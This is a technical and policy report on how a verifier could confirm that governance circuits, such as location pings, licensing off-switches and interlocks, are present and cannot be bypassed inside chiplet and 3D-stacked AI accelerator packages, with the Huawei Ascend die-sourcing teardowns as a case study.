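# Verifying governance features inside chiplet, 2.5D and 3D-stacked AI accelerator packages

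## What an AI accelerator package contains and what a verifier must establish

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the large matrix multiplications behind neural networks. Nvidia, AMD, Google and several Chinese companies design them, and data centres install them by the tens of thousands. In the early 2010s, such a processor normally had a single die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer and carrying circuits. Today an accelerator often has ten or more dies and memory stacks inside one package, the finished unit that holds the dies and connects them to the circuit board. A chiplet is a die designed to work with others in the same package.

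Legislators and researchers have proposed that accelerators carry governance features. A governance feature is circuitry, with its firmware (the low-level software a chip loads at start-up), that reports on or limits how the accelerator is used, as a rule or an agreement requires. A verifier then has to establish that the feature is really there. The verifier may be a regulator, an inspectorate or another state, and will usually have had no part in making the hardware. A package contains many pieces of silicon, often from different companies, and each step of assembly hides some of them from view.

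Manufacturers moved to multi-die packages mainly because of limits on die size and yield, not to make inspection hard. A lithography tool can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits an ordinary die to about 858 square millimetres, and large dies fail more often than small ones. In the simplest model of manufacturing defects, the share of dies with no defect is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the density of defects. With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 45 per cent of dies of 8 square centimetres have no defect, compared with about 89 per cent of dies of 1.2 square centimetres. In a white paper on its chiplet business, AMD (2024) says its reasons for splitting up a processor include better yield and the ability to make each function with the manufacturing process that suits it. The company also acknowledges that assembly adds complexity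 and cost, and that faults introduced in packaging can offset part of the gain.

### The parts of one accelerator

AMD's Instinct MI300X is a convenient example because its construction is well documented and it uses both of the main ways of putting dies together: 2.5D integration, which places dies side by side on an interposer (a layer that carries the wiring between them), and 3D integration, which stacks them. The MI300X dates from 2023 and newer accelerators have overtaken it, but AMD's later parts follow much the same plan with different numbers of dies.

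| Part | Number | What it does | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 8 | Does the arithmetic | AMD designs it; the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre process |
| I/O die | 4 | Holds cache and memory controllers; links the dies to one another and to the outside | AMD designs it; TSMC makes it on a 6-nanometre process |
| HBM3 memory stack | 8 | Stores 24 gigabytes each, 192 in all | A memory manufacturer |
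| Silicon interposer | 1 | Carries wiring between the I/O dies and the memory | TSMC |
| Organic substrate | 1 | Spreads the fine wiring out to the coarser contacts of a circuit board | A substrate manufacturer |

Two compute dies are stacked on each I/O die, which is the 3D part of the package. The four I/O dies sit side by side on the interposer, with the memory stacks along their outer edges, which is the 2.5D part. The interposer is passive, meaning it has wires but no transistors. An active interposer also has transistors, and the I/O dies come close to being active interposers because they contain their own circuits and carry the connections to the dies above.

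High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is itself a 3D assembly. Each stack in the MI300X has twelve memory dies on top of a base die, which handles the traffic between them and the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM and deliver it as finished stacks. One MI300X therefore contains 117 pieces of silicon, made up of 12 logic dies, 104 dies in its eight memory stacks and the interposer. Packages of this type may also contain blank pieces of silicon, which have no circuits and are there to fill gaps and keep the top surface level. A verifier looking for an undeclared die has to account for those as well.

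AMD designed all the logic dies in the MI300X, but future packages could include dies from other companies. AMD sorts chiplets into those it designs itself, those from outside vendors that communicate through standard interfaces, and those that combine its own circuits with an outside vendor's on one die. It presents this openness as a selling point because customers could add their own special-purpose dies. In AMD's scheme, one central die, the "anchor", manages power, error handling and security for the others. It also serves as the root of trust, which means that the security of everything else depends on its keys and start-up code.

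AMD's MI300A uses the same four I/O dies as the MI300X, but one of them carries three general-purpose processor dies instead of two compute dies. AMD designed the I/O die to accept either, so a verifier cannot infer from the bottom layer which dies the assembler placed on top.

### From wafer to finished unit

In the first step of assembly, the foundry or a contractor lowers fine probes onto each die while it is still part of the wafer, runs electrical checks and records which dies work. This matters because one bad die can ruin everything joined to it. If each of the 20 main components of an MI300X (12 logic dies and 8 memory stacks) had a 99 per cent chance of being good, only about 82 per cent of packages would have no bad components, even with perfect assembly.

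The manufacturer then thins the wafer. A standard 300-millimetre wafer starts out roughly three-quarters of a millimetre thick. If the dies have to pass signals from one face to the other, the manufacturer builds copper columns called through-silicon vias into the silicon, then grinds away the back of the wafer until the ends of the columns show. This typically leaves the wafer some tens of micrometres thick.

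TSMC then attaches the compute dies to the I/O dies by hybrid bonding, which joins copper to copper and oxide to oxide without solder. It polishes both surfaces until they are almost atomically flat and presses them together so that the oxide layers stick. Gentle heating then makes the copper pads expand into one another and fuse. The pads in AMD's first hybrid-bonded products are about 9 micrometres apart, and the industry is moving to 6 and below.

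Solder microbumps, tiny beads of solder on copper posts, then join the bonded stacks to the interposer. They are usually spaced 35 to 55 micrometres apart. Connection density grows with the inverse square of the spacing, so a square millimetre holds 625 microbumps at 40 micrometres and about 12,300 hybrid bonds at 9. For a verifier, the practical difference is that a well-equipped workshop can in principle melt the solder and lift a part off again, whereas separating a hybrid bond carries a serious risk of destroying the dies.

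At about the same stage, the assembler places the memory stacks next to the logic on the interposer, also using microbumps. The stacks arrive closed, with the dies inside already stacked, joined and tested by the memory manufacturer. The assembler checks that each stack works but doesn't check what each layer is.

The assembler fills the narrow gaps under the dies with resin to protect the joints, fills the spaces between the dies with moulding compound, and grinds the top flat. The assembler then thins the interposer wafer from below until its vias are exposed, adds larger solder bumps more than 100 micrometres apart, cuts the wafer into units and solders each unit to its substrate. A metal lid or stiffening ring is then attached, with a layer that conducts heat away from the silicon.

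During final test, the tester runs the package at operating speed and high temperature, then sets its configuration, partly by burning fuses that cannot be restored. For example, each compute die in the MI300X has 40 compute units, but AMD enables only 38 so that it can still sell dies with a flaw or two. Final test is also a natural point at which to load identity numbers and cryptographic keys.

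Several companies may handle an accelerator package before it reaches its user. TSMC does hybrid bonding and interposer assembly itself. Contractors known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), the largest of which are ASE and Amkor, often do the substrate attachment and final test. Interviewed by Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, listed a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller as typical stops between the designer and the user. He was concerned about smuggling, but a verifier worried about altered packages has to consider the same stops.

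### What a rule might require

Proposals for governance features differ mostly in what the circuit is supposed to prove or prevent. Location has received the most attention. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the accelerator a fresh random number, the accelerator signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the reply came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 kilometres. Extra delay can only make the accelerator seem farther away than it is. The weak point is that the server locates the key, which shows where the accelerator is only if the key cannot leave it.

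Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the ping-based method with other ways of finding out where exported chips are, including mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning. They judged each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and in more than ten million simulated scenarios inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise added that pings have serious limitations, and he would keep inspections for following up on suspicious results.

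Other proposals govern how an accelerator is used instead of where it is. A metering circuit would keep a signed log of how much computation the accelerator has done, or what kind, so that an inspector could compare it with the owner's declarations. A licensing circuit would stop or slow the accelerator once its current permit runs out. flexHEG, a more ambitious design, would have a secure processor check workloads against rules that the parties can update. The hardware requirements of these proposals differ considerably. A log is worthless if work can bypass the counter, as is a licence if the arithmetic units can run without it.

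US law does not yet address any of these circuits. The Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by 42 votes to 0 (Office of Bill Huizenga, *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*). In June the sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in July the Senate's managers planned to include the measure in their own version of that bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that this was the last approval the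 Act's backers needed and that the text of the defence package was due within days, so at that point the Act was close to passage but not law. An earlier draft, published by the House China Select Committee, defined a "chip security mechanism" only as a software-, firmware- or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical one. The June text (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) keeps that wording and adds examples, which are periodic audits at the user's site, periodic attestations by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, ping-based location checks, and anything else that the Secretary of Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. It contains no procedure for confirming that a mechanism is present in a given unit. The nearest provisions would let the Secretary verify a chip's ownership and location by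 whatever means seem appropriate, demand information about the mechanisms from anyone who designs, makes or sells the product, and require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism that could hinder the chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. The requirements also exclude companies that fabricate chips without designing them, so a firm like AMD would have to provide a mechanism, but TSMC would have no such duty for the dies it makes. The mechanism could also be pure software, and Nvidia has already moved that way. Faisal reports that the company will require specialised cloud firms outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence program, which can track processors for government audits.

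Hardware mechanisms could be required later. The June text has the Secretary assess "enhanced" mechanisms within two years of enactment, including their resistance to tampering and the cost of defeating them at scale, and permits a requirement up to two years after that. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who was reading the committee's version and disclaims any legal expertise, calculates a worst-case wait of about four years. She also regrets that Commerce may keep a register of exported chips but need not, since a register could help to verify a future treaty. Verifying features inside the package would become pressing under such a treaty, because rival states are unlikely to accept each other's software as proof.

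### Three questions about a feature

If a rule requires a particular circuit in every accelerator of a given type, a verifier must establish three things, and evidence about one can be almost useless for establishing another.

*Presence* is whether the circuit exists in the hardware. Design files can suggest that it does, and examining a sample can show that it exists in that sample. If the feature is mostly firmware running on a general-purpose controller, there may be no distinctive circuit to find, and presence then means that the controller is there and running the right code.

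*Coverage* is whether every unit has the feature. A producer who wanted to cheat would do much better to leave it out of one unit in fifty and send those units to a particular customer. If it were missing from every unit, the first honest examination would expose that.

*Dependence* is whether the accelerator can run without the feature. A location circuit that sits on a side connection and responds to server queries can be present in every unit, but it constrains no one if the compute dies work just as well when it is disabled. If the compute dies rely on a licensing circuit for their start-up code, however, they cannot start without it. Photographs of the circuit are not enough to establish dependence, so the verifier needs to study the design, test the hardware, or both, to learn how the circuit connects to the rest of the accelerator and what happens when it stops responding.

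For a conventional chip with a single die, coverage is the easiest of the three to establish. A foundry prints circuits by shining light through masks, glass plates that carry the pattern of each layer. An advanced process needs several dozen masks, and a full set costs a design company millions of dollars, often tens of millions. Every die printed from the set has the same layout, so if the licensing circuit is in the masks, it is in every die, barring defects. A producer who wants some dies without it has to pay for altered masks and run separate wafers through a process that takes months, which leaves records and involves many people. A verifier who has examined a few dies closely and can tie the rest to the same masks therefore has evidence about all of them.

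Even here, the inference can fail, because changing a single wiring layer can disconnect a circuit and needs only one or two new masks, not a whole new set. Fuses and firmware can also make identical dies behave differently. The MI300X, for example, has some compute units disabled for legitimate reasons. Even when the masks establish the layout, a verifier still has to check the configuration of each device.

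Verifying the masks is not enough to verify a whole package, because masks do not determine which dies are assembled together. The silicon in an MI300X comes from at least five designs (compute die, I/O die, memory die, memory base die and interposer), each with its own masks, and the assembler determines which dies go into each package. Even if a verifier knew for certain that every I/O die TSMC ever made to AMD's design contains the required circuit, it would still not know whether the I/O dies in a particular package are of that design.

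Cheating this way would still be hard if the stand-in I/O die had to be made from scratch, which would take a design team and a mask set, much as for a single-die chip. The stand-in would have to match thousands of pads at the right spacing, use the same internal protocols and contain the same cache and memory controllers. But once a second version of the die exists for some other reason, each further package without the feature needs only one of those dies and a different choice at the bonding machine. The second version could be an older revision or one made for a market where the rule does not apply. The June text of the Chip Security Act would allow for such markets, because it lets the Secretary vary the required mechanisms by region and by customer and directs no requirement at chips inside the United States. If an enhanced mechanism ever required new silicon, a designer could lawfully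 produce the same die with and without it, and both versions could go through the same assembly lines.

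## Where in the package a governance mechanism can sit

A substitute die defeats a governance feature only if it replaces the die that carried the feature. Where the designer puts the feature therefore determines which dies a verifier must check for substitution. It also determines what the feature can observe and how hard it is to inspect. In a package like the MI300X, the feature could sit in the compute dies, the I/O dies beneath them, a separate security chiplet, the base dies of the memory stacks, or the interposer, if it has transistors.

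Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the fullest discussion of where to put the mechanism in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In flexHEG, a "guarantee processor" checks workloads, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering. They write that the guarantee processor could be a separate chiplet or part of another die, and they also consider putting it in the memory.

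| Position | What it could observe or block | Who makes it | How a package could lack it | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | Instructions and arithmetic on that die | A leading-edge foundry, usually TSMC | A second version of the die | Poor: billions of the smallest transistors, in a secret design |
| I/O die | Data moving between compute dies, memory and the outside | Usually the same foundry, on an older process | A second version of the die | Fair before assembly, poor once compute dies cover it |
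| Security chiplet | Only what the designer routes through it | Any foundry the parties accept | A different chiplet or a blank in its place | Good |
| HBM base die | Data entering and leaving one memory stack | Formerly the memory manufacturer, now often a logic foundry | A stack with a different base die | Poor: memory dies cover it before the assembler receives it |
| Active interposer | Data moving between chiplets | Possibly an older, trusted foundry | An interposer without the checks | Good before assembly, harder afterwards |

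### Inside the compute dies

A circuit in the compute die can count or stop operations directly, while a circuit anywhere else has to infer them from the traffic. Some of the necessary parts already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on a RAND analysis, lists counters in Nvidia's H100 for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on the chip's external links. A designer could add logic that caps these counts at a limit set by a licence. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's processors also reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control cores, some with access to everything on the chip. New firmware could give these cores a governance role without new silicon, but the verifier would then be checking code on a chip whose design is secret.

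Petrie and Aarne argue for building the guarantee processor into the main chip mainly because, if a company adds it as a separate component, someone can divert a fraction of the accelerators before that step. Putting the processor on the same mask as the main chip removes the step. In a package like the MI300X, this works only if the processor is on the same die as the arithmetic it governs and no second version of that die exists.

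The main weakness of this position is that hardware here is hard to inspect. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that spreading the hardware throughout an accelerator would make it harder to disable, but would also make outside audits difficult and tie the design to one product. They suggest keeping the guarantee processor in dedicated blocks, which the company could open to outside auditors. Auditors could then study those blocks, but would still not know whether the secret logic around them acts on their output. An attacker would also have less hardware to disable.

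### Embedded off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes the opposite approach, scattering the feature across the die. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each performing a simple operation the chip needs to function. One block might do additions, and another might send data left or right depending on the first bit of the data's address. A block would work only while it has usage allowance left.

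The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority that approves use. The authority signs a licence for that number with a private key and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and the block stops when none are left. An old licence is useless because it matches an old number, and an attacker cannot steal the signing key from the chip because the chip never holds it. Petrie chose a lock that closes by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet.

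Most of a block's transistors check signatures. A compact circuit for a standard signature scheme needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion across two dies, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*, so the share would be just under 0.2 per cent. These figures leave out the wiring that carries numbers and licences to and from the blocks. The blocks must also not slow down the operations they control, so Petrie would put them where signals arrive earlier than they need to. The paper presents a design rather than a working chip, but silicon area is unlikely to prevent anyone from building it.

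The design is strongest on dependence because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they perform, then do the same on every other chip. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, not to make a single chip unbreakable. But the protection fails if any route through the chip avoids the blocks, so Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every computing and routing path. The block is easy to audit because it is small and the same design repeats thousands of times. Searching the rest of the die for a way around the blocks is harder because it requires the complete layout, which is among an accelerator company's most closely guarded secrets.

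Petrie also proposes that auditors take apart and image a statistical sample of finished chips. In a package with several compute dies, they would need to examine each die, because one good die is little evidence that the others are good. However, dividing the compute among dies also helps the verifier. If 10,000 blocks were spread evenly over the eight compute dies of an MI300X, each die would have 1,250. Replacing one die with a version that had no blocks would free only an eighth of the arithmetic, so a cheat would have to replace all eight dies to free the whole accelerator.

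### In the I/O dies, on the path of the data

Everything the compute dies of an MI300X fetch or send must pass through the I/O dies. Petrie and Aarne call a flexHEG component in this kind of position an interlock. In their design, it is the only route by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so it can record the traffic or hold it back. They contrast it with a server's management module, which has access to power readings but is off the main path, where an attacker could more easily feed it false data. The interlock also lets an auditor treat the compute dies as a black box, trusting a record of what went in and out without having to understand how the dies work.

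Petrie and Aarne list four places for an interlock: a block within the accelerator die, a chiplet next to it, part of the HBM, or a separate relay or switch. An interlock closer to the arithmetic units has to handle more data. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with other accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 gigabytes a second over the slower PCIe connection that leads to the wider network. If the interlock also encrypted this traffic, so that nobody could read or alter it outside the enclosure, it would need roughly 11 per cent of the H100's computing power for the memory traffic, 3 per cent for NVLink and 0.5 per cent for PCIe. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might be more efficient. Petrie and Aarne also describe a cheaper version that reads data from a buffer and leaves the encryption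 to other hardware.

Observing an accelerator's traffic may not reveal its purpose, because one accelerator's share of a large training run can look like any other matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne therefore put so much weight on the data moving between accelerators. The I/O die is well placed to observe traffic because it handles both the memory and the external links. An interlock on only one of those routes would miss traffic on the other. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing governance proposals, which is that their control is all or nothing and their designers have to know in advance which channel a threat will use.

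An MI300X would need the interlock in all four of its I/O dies, since each serves its own compute dies and memory stacks. A second version of the die, a changed wiring layer or a fuse setting could each defeat the interlock, as they could in a compute die. AMD designs both kinds of die and TSMC manufactures them, so moving the interlock out of the compute die would not make the verifier less dependent on either company, but it would give the verifier something simpler to audit. The best time to inspect the I/O die is before bonding, while it is still exposed.

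### On a chiplet of its own

A separate security chiplet is the easiest part of the package to inspect. It can be small and use an older manufacturing process, whose larger features are easier to image, and it can come from a foundry that all parties accept. Petrie and Aarne expect a dedicated guarantee processor to be much easier to audit than a whole accelerator, partly because its designer could publish everything about it without revealing trade secrets. Auditors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, so that a back door in one could not determine the outcome by itself.

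The same qualities make the chiplet easy to replace. It has relatively few connections, and an assembler could put something else in its spot on the interposer.

A designer can guard against this by making the other dies depend on the chiplet, as they do on the "anchor" die in AMD's scheme, but an attacker then has only one component to defeat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the same point about a guarantee processor placed between the chip and the outside world, which is easier to protect physically but becomes a single point of failure. The alternative is to send all the data through the chiplet, but this slows the package down. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) rejected combining a passive interposer with one or more security chiplets, partly because the chiplets would become a bottleneck for everything else in the package. The bottleneck would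 be far worse in an accelerator that moves terabytes a second than in their test system, which used very simple processors.

A separate chiplet, then, is simple to audit but also simple to replace, while a feature spread through the compute die is hard to audit and hard to remove. The better choice depends on what the verifier can demand. A domestic regulator could perhaps compel a company to disclose the full layout of its compute die, and could then use an off-switch built into that die, where it is hard to remove. A rival state is unlikely to get that layout, so it would probably do better with a small chiplet whose design is published, and focus on watching assembly and confirming that the chiplet is in every package. Cryptographic authentication between dies could make a replacement chiplet fail, but only if the compute dies contain a circuit that blocks operation without the correct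 response. The verifier would have to audit that circuit too, so a separate chiplet reduces the need to inspect the compute die but does not eliminate it.

### In the base die of the memory

Petrie and Aarne argue for HBM on both industrial and technical grounds. All leading accelerators need it, it is difficult to manufacture, and a memory design carries over from one accelerator to another more easily than most other components. A processor in the base die would also have direct access to the data the accelerator is working on. It could save snapshots of memory for an audit, or repeat a random fraction of the calculations to check that the compute dies did what their owner claimed. Petrie also suggests the logic layers of HBM as a shielded location for some of the off-switch blocks.

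When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, HBM had little or no programmable computing ability, but its base die has since become much more capable. Up to the HBM3E generation, manufacturers made the base die with the same kind of process as the memory dies above it, which is poorly suited to complex logic. TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025), citing the German outlet HardwareLUXX, reported that TSMC would use its 12-nanometre logic process for HBM4 base dies and a 3-nanometre one for custom base dies in the next generation, HBM4E. SK Hynix confirms in its account of TSMC's 2026 symposium that it has used TSMC's logic processes for base dies since HBM4. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own foundry on a 4-nanometre process, according to Kwon (2026) in the Korean-language *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나*. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*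 that Micron has confirmed that TSMC will make its next base die, and that SK Hynix is reportedly considering Intel as well.

Control over the design is shifting too. On 26 August 2026, in *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Expands With NVHBM*, Nvidia announced a base die that contains its own memory controller, the circuit that schedules every read and write. In ordinary HBM systems, the controller is on the accelerator's side. Several memory manufacturers are to offer NVHBM, Nvidia will use the same technology in its future processors, and Amazon's chip design unit, Annapurna Labs, is the first outside partner. The motive is commercial. Nvidia says moving the controller frees up to 25 per cent more area on the compute die, which is far more than Petrie's security blocks would take up. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) cautions that Nvidia has not disclosed the baseline for this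 comparison and that standard HBM4E is not yet shipping.

For governance, the main consequence is that a feature in the base die, next to the memory controller, could block reads and writes as well as monitor them, leaving the compute dies with little to work on. Substitute memory would also be harder to find. Counterpoint Research explains that an ordinary HBM stack connects to the accelerator through a published interface with more than 2,000 signal pins, designed to let stacks from different manufacturers work with the same accelerator. NVHBM replaces this interface with a narrower, private link, so a standard stack could not be substituted for NVHBM, and someone trying to cheat would need a second version of Nvidia's base die.

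It is less clear whom the verifier has to trust. Counterpoint Research describes NVHBM as a single Nvidia design that the memory companies build to order. Park (2026), in the Korean-language *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리*, reports industry claims that Nvidia asked all three manufacturers to have the base die made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and that Samsung is preparing to use TSMC for part of its work. If so, one foundry would make the compute dies, the interposer and the memory base dies of many accelerators. A verifier would have fewer factories to watch, but could no longer count on the memory makers as an independent check. In Nvidia's own products, Nvidia would design both the arithmetic circuits and the circuit that monitors them. In Amazon's products, the monitor would be more independent because it would come from a competitor, though Amazon may not want that.

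This may overstate Nvidia's control for now. Park quotes Yoon Ji-won, a researcher at the Korean university KAIST, who says the memory companies still lead most of the work and chip designers are at the stage of making requests. Park adds that each memory company's expertise is still needed to join a customer's controller to its memory and test the result. A verifier should therefore not assume base dies from three suppliers would be identical even if they all contained the same Nvidia controller.

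A base die also handles only the traffic of its own stack. Accelerators usually spread data across all their stacks for speed, so one base die in an MI300X would handle about an eighth of the data. Calculations that stay within the caches never reach it. Software on the accelerator could also encrypt data before writing it to memory. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all memory traffic would take about 11 per cent of an H100's computing power, a loss that a determined cheat might accept. The feature would need to detect or refuse encrypted data, which is harder than taking a snapshot.

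### In an active interposer

Nabeel and colleagues assume that the chiplets may be malicious. In their design, a company buys chiplets on the open market, has an active interposer made at a trusted foundry, and assembles the package in a trusted facility. All communication between chiplets and shared memory goes through the interposer. Since a trusted foundry is unlikely to have the latest manufacturing process, the design uses an older process only for the security circuits and the connecting network, and other manufacturers make the fast processors.

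The interposer has a monitor in front of each shared memory, with a list of policies. The monitor checks the sender's identity, the address and in some cases the data of each read or write request against the list, and drops any request that no policy allows. A chiplet cannot impersonate another because the interposer's own ports attach the identity to each request. It also cannot read traffic meant for other chiplets, because the interposer never delivers that traffic to it.

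Nabeel and colleagues tested the idea in simulation, with 64 small ARM processor cores on four chiplets and another four chiplets of memory. The monitors stopped a core from overwriting another core's results and from writing a secret key to a forbidden part of memory. The security circuits raised power consumption by 13 per cent and the longest signal delay by 1 per cent. The package needed no extra silicon area because the chiplets on top already determined the interposer's size. Those figures are for monitors with two kinds of policy and 16 policies of each kind, and most of the overheads grew steeply as the number of policies increased.

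They also criticise an earlier proposal by Valamehr and colleagues, which stacked a monitoring die on top of an ordinary processor. That monitor relied on special connections inside the processor, which an untrusted manufacturer could sabotage. The active interposer avoids this problem because it can monitor the chiplets' traffic without relying on the chiplets themselves. This is an advantage over a security chiplet that depends on other chiplets to report to it.

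The results do not transfer directly to AI accelerators. The simulated memory chiplets held one megabyte each, and the same monitors may not be able to check terabytes a second with similar overhead. More fundamentally, Nabeel and colleagues distrust only the chiplets and assume that the assembler and the user are honest, while a regulator or treaty partner may have to suspect those two above all. Their design does not address physical attacks by the user or anything that happens inside a single chiplet.

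Leaving out the monitors would require a different interposer with all the same connections. Replacing the interposer after assembly would be very difficult because every other part is attached to it, but an assembler could use one without monitors from the start. Accelerator companies would also have to redesign packages such as the MI300X that have passive interposers. AMD's I/O dies already offer much of the same control over traffic, though without the independent foundry.

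### Putting the hardware outside the package

None of these positions avoids the need to know what is inside the package. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a case for putting the verification hardware elsewhere. A feature built into an accelerator relies on the same chip to do the work and to check it, so security has to be traded off against speed and release dates. The state being inspected may control the designer and the foundry. A flaw in the silicon cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues also point out that Nvidia's accelerators lack a region reserved for security and rely on a control processor with broader duties. Petrie and Aarne describe the same processor as a promising host because of its wide access.

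Separate devices could tap the network between accelerators or measure the accelerators' power consumption. The parties could agree on a simple, published design for these devices, supervise their manufacture and take apart a random sample. They could also attach the devices to existing accelerators, which would save a lot of time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

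The main objection to an external device is that it is easier to separate from the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this problem with retrofitted hardware and propose a tamper-resistant enclosure around both the device and the accelerator. They still favour replacing the network card with an interlock, because data centres already use cards from different manufacturers. The interlock would cover traffic to the wider network. However, accelerators in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, at about seven times the rate on the H100, and much of that traffic never reaches the card.

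Baker and colleagues also note that a verifier using external devices has to infer what an accelerator is doing, whereas built-in features can report it directly. The external approach therefore suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Close coverage could also require one device per accelerator, or millions in all. To capture everything that passes between accelerators, the parties would have to modify communication hardware that is proprietary or shares a package with the accelerator. Where it shares the package, the external tap would have to sit inside the package too, and a verifier would again have to establish which dies the assembler had used.

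## How dies and memory stacks come to be substituted

A different die can go unnoticed in a package if it fits the same pads, follows the same protocols and does the same work as the declared one. No one is publicly known to have left out a governance feature this way, though no law yet requires one in an accelerator. The closest evidence comes from export controls, which have given companies and smugglers strong reasons to hide where a die or memory stack came from.

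### The dies in Huawei's Ascend accelerators

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's. The original Ascend 910, from 2019, had one compute die, one I/O die and four stacks of HBM2, an early generation of HBM. Two more pieces only stabilised the package, according to Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. TSMC made the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, in line with US export rules. Later Ascend dies should therefore have come from another foundry, most likely SMIC, the largest in China.

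In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, opened at least one Ascend 910B, a successor to the 910, and found a TSMC-made die. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported this on 22 October, citing people familiar with the unpublished analysis. TSMC replied that it had contacted the US Commerce Department about this and did not know of any investigation into TSMC. In the same week, according to Tom's Hardware, TSMC indicated that Huawei had tried to get the 910B made through a proxy, and that TSMC had discovered the plan and refused. If so, TSMC refused too late to keep its die out of the accelerator that TechInsights opened.

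Reuters soon named a possible proxy, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Two sources told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered dies identical to the one in Huawei's 910B accelerator and that TSMC had stopped shipping to it, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. Two design teams working separately would not arrive at identical dies, so the match is strong evidence that the Sophgo order and the 910B were connected. It does not show who passed the dies on, which Reuters said was still unclear. The US government opened an investigation and later ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China, according to Han's Korean-language *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래* (2026).

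A year later TechInsights found the same thing in the next model, the Ascend 910C, which uses two of the dies. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses, and Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results on 3 October. TechInsights had examined several samples and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. The memory was HBM2E, two generations behind what leading accelerators then used. According to a fuller copy of the Bloomberg text, it came from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another. TSMC did not dispute the finding. In a reply quoted by Notebookcheck, it said that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then.

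The accelerators worked normally, and it took teardowns to establish publicly who had made their parts. The teardowns could not show how the parts got there or how many other units had the same ones. The best public source for quantities is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC.

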